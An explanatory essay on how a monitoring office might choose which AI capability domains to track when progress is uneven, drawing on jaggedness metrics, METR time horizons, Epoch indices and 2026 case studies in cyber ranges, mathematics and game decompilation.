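# Choosing which capability domains to monitor when AI progress is uneven

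## What uneven progress means and why it makes monitoring a sampling problem

AI capability monitoring means regularly measuring what AI systems can do, so that governments, companies and the public learn of large advances soon after they happen. Nobody can measure every ability, so whoever does the monitoring has to divide abilities into areas and choose which to watch. The choice matters because abilities improve at very different speeds, and a test of one may not show the state of the others. A system can be far better than most people at one task and worse than most people at another that looks much like it.

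A small office, for example, might have to warn its government of such advances. It divides AI capability into five domains, or classes of tasks that it treats as single units: coding, science, persuasion, autonomous work (long jobs that a system carries out without supervision) and physical tasks. These five domains are its sampling frame, which is what survey statisticians call the list from which they choose people to interview. The office can follow only three domains, and it picks coding, science and autonomous work. For coding, it gives every new model the same 500 programming problems and counts the correct solutions. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. The count, repeated for each new model and taken as a sign of coding ability, is an indicator. Indicators can also come from other sources. For autonomous work, the office might use the number of firms that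 let AI systems work overnight. All the office's indicators together make up its monitoring set.

A domain is instrumented only if at least one of its indicators would show a large advance soon after it happened, so having a test labeled as measuring that domain isn't enough.

The office is worse off than a pollster, who can learn a good deal about millions of voters by interviewing a thousand picked at random from a nearly complete list. The office made up its own list of domains and picked three for a reason, probably that good tests existed for them. Whatever makes a domain easy to test may also affect how fast AI progresses in it. This approach might still work with human subjects. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but that this isn't true of AI systems. Her claim is a little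 strong, since scores on different benchmarks do rise together to some degree. Still, how much the office should worry about the two domains it doesn't watch depends on how much the three it does watch reveal about them.

### Where "jagged" comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before the current word for it was in use. He wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, since natural selection has worked on perception and movement for a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. This pattern, known as "Moravec's paradox", does not always hold, so the office cannot choose its domains simply by watching whatever people find difficult.

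Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines, and AI researchers look at only part of that range. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, because they find them uninteresting, and tasks that are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts, because they have nothing to work on. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show the paradox whether or not it holds in general. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem too hard for machines until deep learning changed that in about 2012.

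Newer measurements only partly fit the evolutionary explanation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden thing still exists, was among the weakest, as Moravec's argument would predict. Social cognition was among the strongest, even though it is also an ancient human skill. The eight abilities ranked in much the same order across systems, so the unevenness is not specific to one company's model.

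The word "jagged" entered the field with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper that now has a journal version (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026). In its experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked either alone or with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. About half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned clearly better grades. The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they used looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and a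 briefing on how to write prompts. The two assignments looked about equally difficult to the consultants, but only the first lay inside the "jagged technological frontier".

The experiment shows that such a pair of assignments exists. It can't show how common such pairs are, because the researchers pretested and revised the tasks until each set fell on the intended side, and only one task fell outside. They acknowledge this limitation. Narayanan's complaint that somebody chose the tasks also applies here, in a milder form.

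Unevenness also exists within individual assignments. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error among prompts that look alike, where rephrasing can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A domain as broad as "science" may therefore be as uneven as the office's whole list.

### Whether it will last

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that uneven progress may persist for a long time. If she is right, the office cannot simply wait for it to end. One reason she gives is that developers can train a model on far more practice problems when a computer can check the answers, so mathematics and code improve faster than business strategy or planning a child's summer. Tasks also differ in how easily a user can give the model the context it needs.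 A programmer can paste in a codebase, but nobody can paste in the knowledge of which university finance guide is out of date and whom to phone about it. In some settings, such as military use, opponents try to make the system fail, which doesn't happen in a friendly laboratory. Physical work also lags behind cognitive work, and some jobs that seem purely cognitive depend on physical experience. A senior chemist giving advice by video call, for example, draws on decades of handling equipment.

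The point about opponents is partly about where people can safely use AI, which is different from what AI can do. The other three points are directly about capability.

People on the other side expect a general remedy for the unevenness. In one version, AI systems become "drop-in remote workers" that can do anything a human employee does at a computer. In another, they take over AI research and fix their own remaining weaknesses. Analytics India Magazine reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that simple mistakes in school mathematics and counting "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the breadth of human ability). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the second plan requires a system without basic human learning abilities to solve a problem that people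 have failed to solve for most of a century. That objection has less force now that AI does a real share of the research. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", measured in November how coding agents speed up the company's own work and also examined where their performance remains uneven.

A subtler version of the passing-stage view accepts that the weak spots will stay relatively weak. It holds that AI ability is growing so fast, while human ability stays nearly fixed, that even AI's weakest areas will eventually pass human level. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, attributes this argument to Tomas Pueyo. Mollick doubts it, partly because models lack lasting memory and that gap may be hard to close.

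The disagreement matters less to the office than it seems to, because the office exists to report when AI passes the human level in each domain. Toner's view is compatible with AI surpassing people at everything in the long run, and in Pueyo's view AI still passes the human level on different dates in different domains.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model is. It treats jaggedness as a departure from the human pattern. People are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

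The calculation starts by placing the model's score on each task on a human scale:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 1 means that the model performs one standard deviation above the human average. Because a wildly superhuman result on one task would swamp everything else, they then clip z at a limit C, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

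J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − mean z)² ]

J is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people at every task, and it can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition with a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, so z = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, here 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both tests but mostly on the puzzles, and J fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues read the drop of about 0.60 as a sign that the model's abilities were becoming smoother.

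Suppose, for illustration, that we add a third task to the profile, folding laundry with a robot arm, and that both models score two standard deviations below people on it.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | J, two tasks | Laundry (invented) | J, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 | −2.00 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 | −2.00 | 1.76 |

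The trend changes direction even though the models and their published scores stay the same. The newer model is much less jagged than the older one when measured on two tasks, but slightly more jagged when measured on three. If the puzzles were replaced with a second mathematics test on which each model did as well as on the first, J would be 0 for both models.

The choice of human baseline has a similar effect. The mathematics score compares the model with people good enough to enter a selective competition. If the baseline were ordinary adults, the score would probably be clipped at 3, and J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 2.01.

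Part of the smoothing may also come from the maximum scores on the two tests. A perfect score gives z = 2.50 on AIME and z = 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model with perfect scores on both has a J of 0.47, however uneven its abilities are beyond what the tests cover.

None of this counts against the formula. Its inventors offer it as a method, with the two tasks as an illustration, and they warn that too few categories can conceal spikes. But the office can't use J to choose which domains to put on its list, because somebody has to make the list before anyone can compute J.

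### Three ways to miss an advance

If a large advance happens and the office reports nothing, the simplest explanation is that the domain was missing from the frame. In early December 2026, US agencies and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, after advances in breaking existing methods. Code-breaking is not among the office's five domains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI, drew the general lesson that AI will gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", and that anyone who trusts a closed list of what it will do is starting from a bad premise. A missing domain is the hardest of these failures to guard against, because nothing in the office's records shows that the domain is missing.

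A domain can also be on the list without anyone tracking it, as is the case for persuasion and physical tasks. The office is at least aware that it knows nothing about them, so it can tell its government and ask for money.

The remaining possibility is that the office tracked the domain with an indicator that barely moves when the capability does. This failure is the most likely to produce false confidence, because flat scores look reassuring. The usual cause is a test that has become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on AIME, so even a far stronger mathematician could score only slightly higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR warns that these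 capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure.

A test can also be too hard, or depend too much on one weak skill. In Mollick's slide deck example, models could already summarise a book well, but poor image generation held back the finished deck until Google fixed it, and then performance on the whole task jumped at once. An indicator that scored only finished decks would have stayed near the bottom while most of the necessary ability built up. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) makes the related point that judging AI by its worst performance is less cautious than it sounds, because by the time the worst result matches a person's, the average and the best are far beyond that.

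Which of these failures a missed advance counts as depends on how the office draws its domains. If it had filed code-breaking under "science", its frame would have been complete. But if its science indicator consisted of examination questions, it would still have missed the advance, because the indicator was insensitive to it. Broader domains leave fewer capabilities out of the frame, but each indicator then has to cover more of them.

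So the office has to choose the number of domains and the domains themselves together. If coding and science nearly always move together, tracking both adds little information, and two well-spread domains may reveal more than three convenient ones. If the office had picked its three domains at random from the five, and all three instruments had worked, it would have had a two in five chance of missing the fastest-moving one. But it chose them for convenience, so it can't rely on that figure, which doesn't cover code-breaking anyway.

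## How fast different domains have moved

Suppose that over a year the office's coding score rises from 40% to 80% and its science score from 70% to 85%. These percentages don't establish that coding moved faster. The 15 points in science may have been harder to gain than the 40 in coding, since the value of a point depends on which questions the test's makers included. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that. The essay accepts that benchmark scores roughly put models in the right order. However, the order alone doesn't show how fast models have improved in each domain.

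### Human time as a common unit

METR measures models by time horizon instead of points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A domain's speed is then measured by how many months the best models' horizon takes to double.

To find a horizon, METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

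p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 on METR's software tasks, where β averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

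The horizon is not a measure of how long a model can work alone, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

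The method works only where longer tasks are harder, and in video understanding they are barely harder. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study of nine existing benchmarks, includes the case of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about clips of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, β is only about 0.14, and the curve reaches 50% only for clips longer than a thousand minutes. That doesn't mean the model can do 17 hours of human work. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as a question about a short one. A person with a video player can also skip ahead, so clip length is also a poor guide to human time. METR excluded any benchmark on which most models had a β below 0.25.

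The relation between how long a task takes people and how often models fail at it can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time predicted the failures of weaker models, but the best models did nearly as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. So the office could become unable to use human time to measure progress in a domain just when AI has become very good at it.

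### The 2025 baseline

For the nine-benchmark study, METR relied mostly on scores published by others. Where it had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, it estimated both h and β. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a β of 0.6 and chose the h that made the curve's average over all the tasks match the model's actual score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. Some of the human times were rougher than that. For one mathematics benchmark, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself answering questions. For another, he assumed that the longest question in a contest takes five times as long as the shortest.

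In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons in these domains doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Part of the gap may come from one narrow weakness, since OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

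Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for driving, because the time between failures is already a meaningful measure of performance, and found a doubling about every 20 months. At that pace a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months in a domain that doubles every four months.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the choice of benchmarks favors fast growth, which weakens that result. METR says people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, it adds that most developers, itself included, write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. A domain in which progress is ten years off is therefore unlikely to get a benchmark. The nine benchmarks also barely covered management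 or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. And because OSWorld was almost the only source on domains with short horizons, METR couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

### What 2026 measurements add

Software has the most new data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks and new testing software, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the top model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Both changes came from the new tasks and software rather than from progress in AI, since the models were the same.

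Models soon outgrew the new tasks too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more for long horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

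Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the growth rate less than the horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

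Some doublings of the time horizon are easier for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. The usual formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters for comparisons between domains because some domains start in the range where difficulty barely rises. Computer use, for example, had a horizon of about two minutes in early 2025. If its tasks behave like software tasks, which can't be assumed, its horizon could double several times in quick succession without AI getting much better at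 computer use.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extends METR's suite to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, models kept improving on tasks that a program can check but were weaker on work that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results don't show how fast models are improving at judgment.

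*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all of which focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which is the advantage Toner pointed to, so progress in other domains may not have sped up as much.

Automatic checking doesn't guarantee a speedup, though. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at the dates of actual discoveries instead of benchmarks. The pace has clearly changed for software vulnerabilities and mathematics. METR also collected the records for seven optimization problems, including file compression, computer chess and matrix multiplication, and found no clear acceleration in any of them by August. A computer can easily score most of these problems, and AI had contributed to the records in two. An office that put all easily checked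 work into one domain would have missed the difference in pace between these problems and the other two fields.

AI time horizons are much lower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts from benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Extending METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

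The benchmark figure in that comparison is extrapolated beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably. The 80% standard also makes the internal figures look especially low. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same OpenAI publication that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. By that figure, the 50% horizon at OpenAI is probably around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. Success also varied greatly by type of task. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

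Even if Naam's ratio is several times too high, it is about as large as the gap METR found between software and computer use. Comparing a benchmark horizon in one domain with a workplace horizon in another therefore can't show which domain is ahead.

Old baselines also go out of date at different rates. If the computer-use horizon has kept doubling every four months since March 2025, it has grown nearly fortyfold as of December 2026, from two minutes to more than an hour. If it has doubled every six months instead, it is about 23 minutes. At its old pace, the self-driving horizon would have only doubled. These are projections, but they show that the 2025 figure is a poor guide to computer use today.

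### Why Epoch's domain scores can't settle it

Epoch AI also publishes separate capability scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which appear to suit the office's needs. These are versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The mathematics version, for example, uses only a model's results on mathematics benchmarks.

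But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these scores to compare long-run progress. The raw scores have no natural unit, so Epoch rescales them in each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Every domain therefore shows the same 20-point rise between those two models.

Suppose that between the two models the raw mathematics score rose from 1 to 3 and the raw software score from 1 to 2. Mathematics gained twice as much, but both published scores rose from 130 to 150. A later model with raw scores of 3.5 in mathematics and 2.25 in software would get 155 in both, even though it again gained twice as much in mathematics. If its raw software score were 2.5 instead, its published software score would be 160, and the office would see a sudden jump.

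So the scores can reveal a jump or a model's relative strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses them to show that Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. The scores compare AI models with each other, so a high software score doesn't mean that a model is close to human programmers.

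The cybersecurity version draws on 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none in that field. Its scale has the same limitation.

### A weak domain can be the fastest-growing one

The office needs to know two separate facts about each domain, how good AI is and how fast it is improving. In an invented example, AI's time horizon is eight hours in coding and doubles every six months, while in computer use it is five minutes and doubles every three months.

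| Months from now | Coding | Computer use | Coding ÷ computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 96 |
| 12 | 32 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes | 24 |
| 24 | 128 hours | 21 hours | 6 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 341 hours | 1.5 |

In the first year, the horizon for coding grows fourfold, a gain of 24 hours, while the horizon for computer use grows sixteenfold, a gain of only 75 minutes. On an ordinary chart, computer use would look almost flat despite its faster growth. A government that wants to know when AI can do a full day's work would find that coding has already passed that point and computer use will reach it in about 20 months.

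The time until the weaker domain catches up is

months = log₂(h₁ ÷ h₂) ÷ (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

where h₁ and d₁ are the horizon and doubling time of the stronger domain, and h₂ and d₂ those of the weaker one. Here it is 6.58 ÷ (1/3 − 1/6), or a little over 39 months.

This answer depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the computer-use horizon doubles every four months, it would take 79 months to catch up with coding. If its fast growth comes only from an easy stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in software, it may never catch up. For example, if its doubling time lengthened to six months once the horizon reached 30 minutes, coding's horizon would remain about 39 times as long for as long as both trends lasted.

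The office can still use the doubling times to decide how often to test. After a year without a new measurement, its figure for computer use would be too low by a factor of 16 and its figure for coding by a factor of 4. For a domain that doubles every 20 months, the figure would be too low by a factor of only 1.5. The office should therefore retest computer use most often, even though that is where AI is weakest.

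## Domains that jumped, and who was measuring them

A retesting schedule helps only with domains the office has a test for. In 2026 AI advanced sharply in at least three areas: attacking computer networks, research mathematics, and rebuilding the source code of finished programs. Observers had very different ways of measuring the three, and they learned of some advances much sooner than others.

### Offensive cyber capability

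The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI's ability to attack computer systems since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short hacking puzzles, and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

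Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was public within a week, since the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog on April 14. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The step count had therefore given some warning before the first success, which a record of completed attacks alone could not have done.

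AISI warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range that had defeated every earlier model. AISI also struggled to keep its time horizon estimates for short hacking tasks up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend too. AISI couldn't say by how much, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the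 limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

AISI's next test was Zero Energy, a better-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and published on December 1. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

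This domain was instrumented by the office's definition, but the public result came later than the November test dates suggest. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, which hobbyists were using by mid-October, more than six weeks before AISI published. At 100%, the success rate also can't measure how far the newer models exceed what the range requires, though time and cost still can to some extent. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

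Other tests of the same two models gave a different impression of the advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of short tasks, among other things.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evasion | 51% | 52% |
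| AISI, Zero Energy | no successes | all 11 completed runs |

An office with only the first row would have reported a small improvement, and one with only the third would have reported none, even though the scale left room for higher scores. Irregular reported a sharp increase overall but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether Zero Energy counts as such a target is debatable, since nobody was defending it.

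The developer, OpenAI, had the earliest information. In August, it announced that its preliminary tests of the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. That was more than three months before AISI published its range result.

### The same advance in a public index

Epoch AI's general index largely leaves out cybersecurity, so anyone who relied on it would have learned little about progress in that field. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialized model can get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

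Epoch AI published a separate cyber score on June 11, two months after the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, fewer than the score uses now. It placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

In the meantime some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. They had two understandable reasons. Some of the published scores came from an early version of the model, and many of the benchmarks were close to their maximum. The formula behind Epoch's index shows how much a nearly saturated test can hide:

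predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If α is 1 and two models' capabilities are one unit apart, they score 50% and 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability. On a benchmark four units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

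In June, two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were still hard enough to show the gap. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own testing, SecurityWeek reported.

The cyber score also depended on specialists publishing their results. Epoch read several of AISI's figures off published charts. It had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on AISI's second range because AISI reported the number of completed attempts but not the average number of steps.

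Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it counted disclosures. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June there were about 1,500, over three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These counts reflect effort as well as ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had funded a search with them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers already used AI scanners.

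### Research mathematics

Mathematics was much better covered. All the benchmarks in Epoch's mathematics score were already in its general index. The best known is FrontierMath, which Epoch introduced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them at first. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 40% on the three easier tiers.

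In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems. FrontierMath scores had shown rapid progress toward research-level work, but nobody could predict from them when AI would settle an open problem. A benchmark of this type contains only problems that somebody has already solved, so a model could get a perfect score and still never settle an open one. A model that fails half the test may also find the one idea that a particular open problem needs, especially if people run it many times and can check the result.

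Some people were tracking open problems directly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing more than a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős, and Terence Tao keeps a public log of AI contributions to solving them. Epoch added a set of unsolved problems to FrontierMath in January 2026. So a suitable indicator existed before most of the year's results, although it was new and specialized.

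A count of solved problems also lags behind improvements in a model. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems, the count will probably be zero. If the chance rises tenfold, to 1%, the count will still be zero 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 5%, the model will almost certainly solve at least one. An office monitoring the count could therefore see nothing during much of the improvement, then several solutions in quick succession.

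People noticed these results soon after they came out because the problems were famous. It is harder to tell how long the ability had existed by then. The date of a solution shows only that a system could solve the problem by that day, and an earlier system might have solved it if anyone had tried.

### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

Companies usually sell software as machine code, which people can hardly read. Decompilation turns it back into readable source code. Hobbyists decompile old video games to repair, modify or preserve them. Many aim for a "matching" decompilation, in which the rebuilt code compiles into the same bytes as the original. Matching a game of moderate size used to take a team years.

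An early sign of change came from Chris Lewis, a hobbyist decompiling a 1999 snowboarding game, who remarked in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* on how little had been written about the subject. In a later post, *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could match about 79% of the game's functions (the separate pieces of code that make up a program). Willison (2025) shared this with a wider audience of programmers on December 6, 2025. Lewis recounts in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that the project went quickly from about 25% to 58% matched, then slowed and stalled at around 75%. It was eventually completed, but Lewis credits that more to the hobbyist community than to any model.

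Stronger evidence came in October 2026. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) described using AI agents for three months to decompile an unnamed first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identified the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reported that 83% of its functions matched the original byte for byte. On October 15, decomp.dev, where hobbyists shared tools and followed each project's progress, announced that it was closing. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reported that the site's administrator told users AI had broken the community side of the work.

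The delay depends on which advance counts as the jump. Ten months passed between Willison's post and the October press coverage. But the administrator singled out recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still calling upcoming in August. If that model was the jump, hobbyists noticed it within about two and a half months, without any formal test.

Formal tests existed by then. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark of reverse-engineering problems. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of them on one attempt, and GPT-6 Astra 88.0%. Epoch and METR had also launched MirrorCode in June, which tests the related skill of rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best model scored 56%. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* (gambiconf) reports that one hobbyist had built a private benchmark, on which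 an AI system matched 74% of functions.

The progress counters on decomp.dev were probably the closest thing to a long-running public indicator. They showed what share of each game people had rebuilt, when every fraction of a percent took real work. But nobody had designed them to measure AI, and they became harder to interpret just as AI improved. The administrator could no longer tell which projects were mainly human work, and called what remained "a hollow numbers game". A rising counter could mean a better model, more spending or more people. To use these records, an office would have needed to record from the start which model did what.

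### Three different gaps

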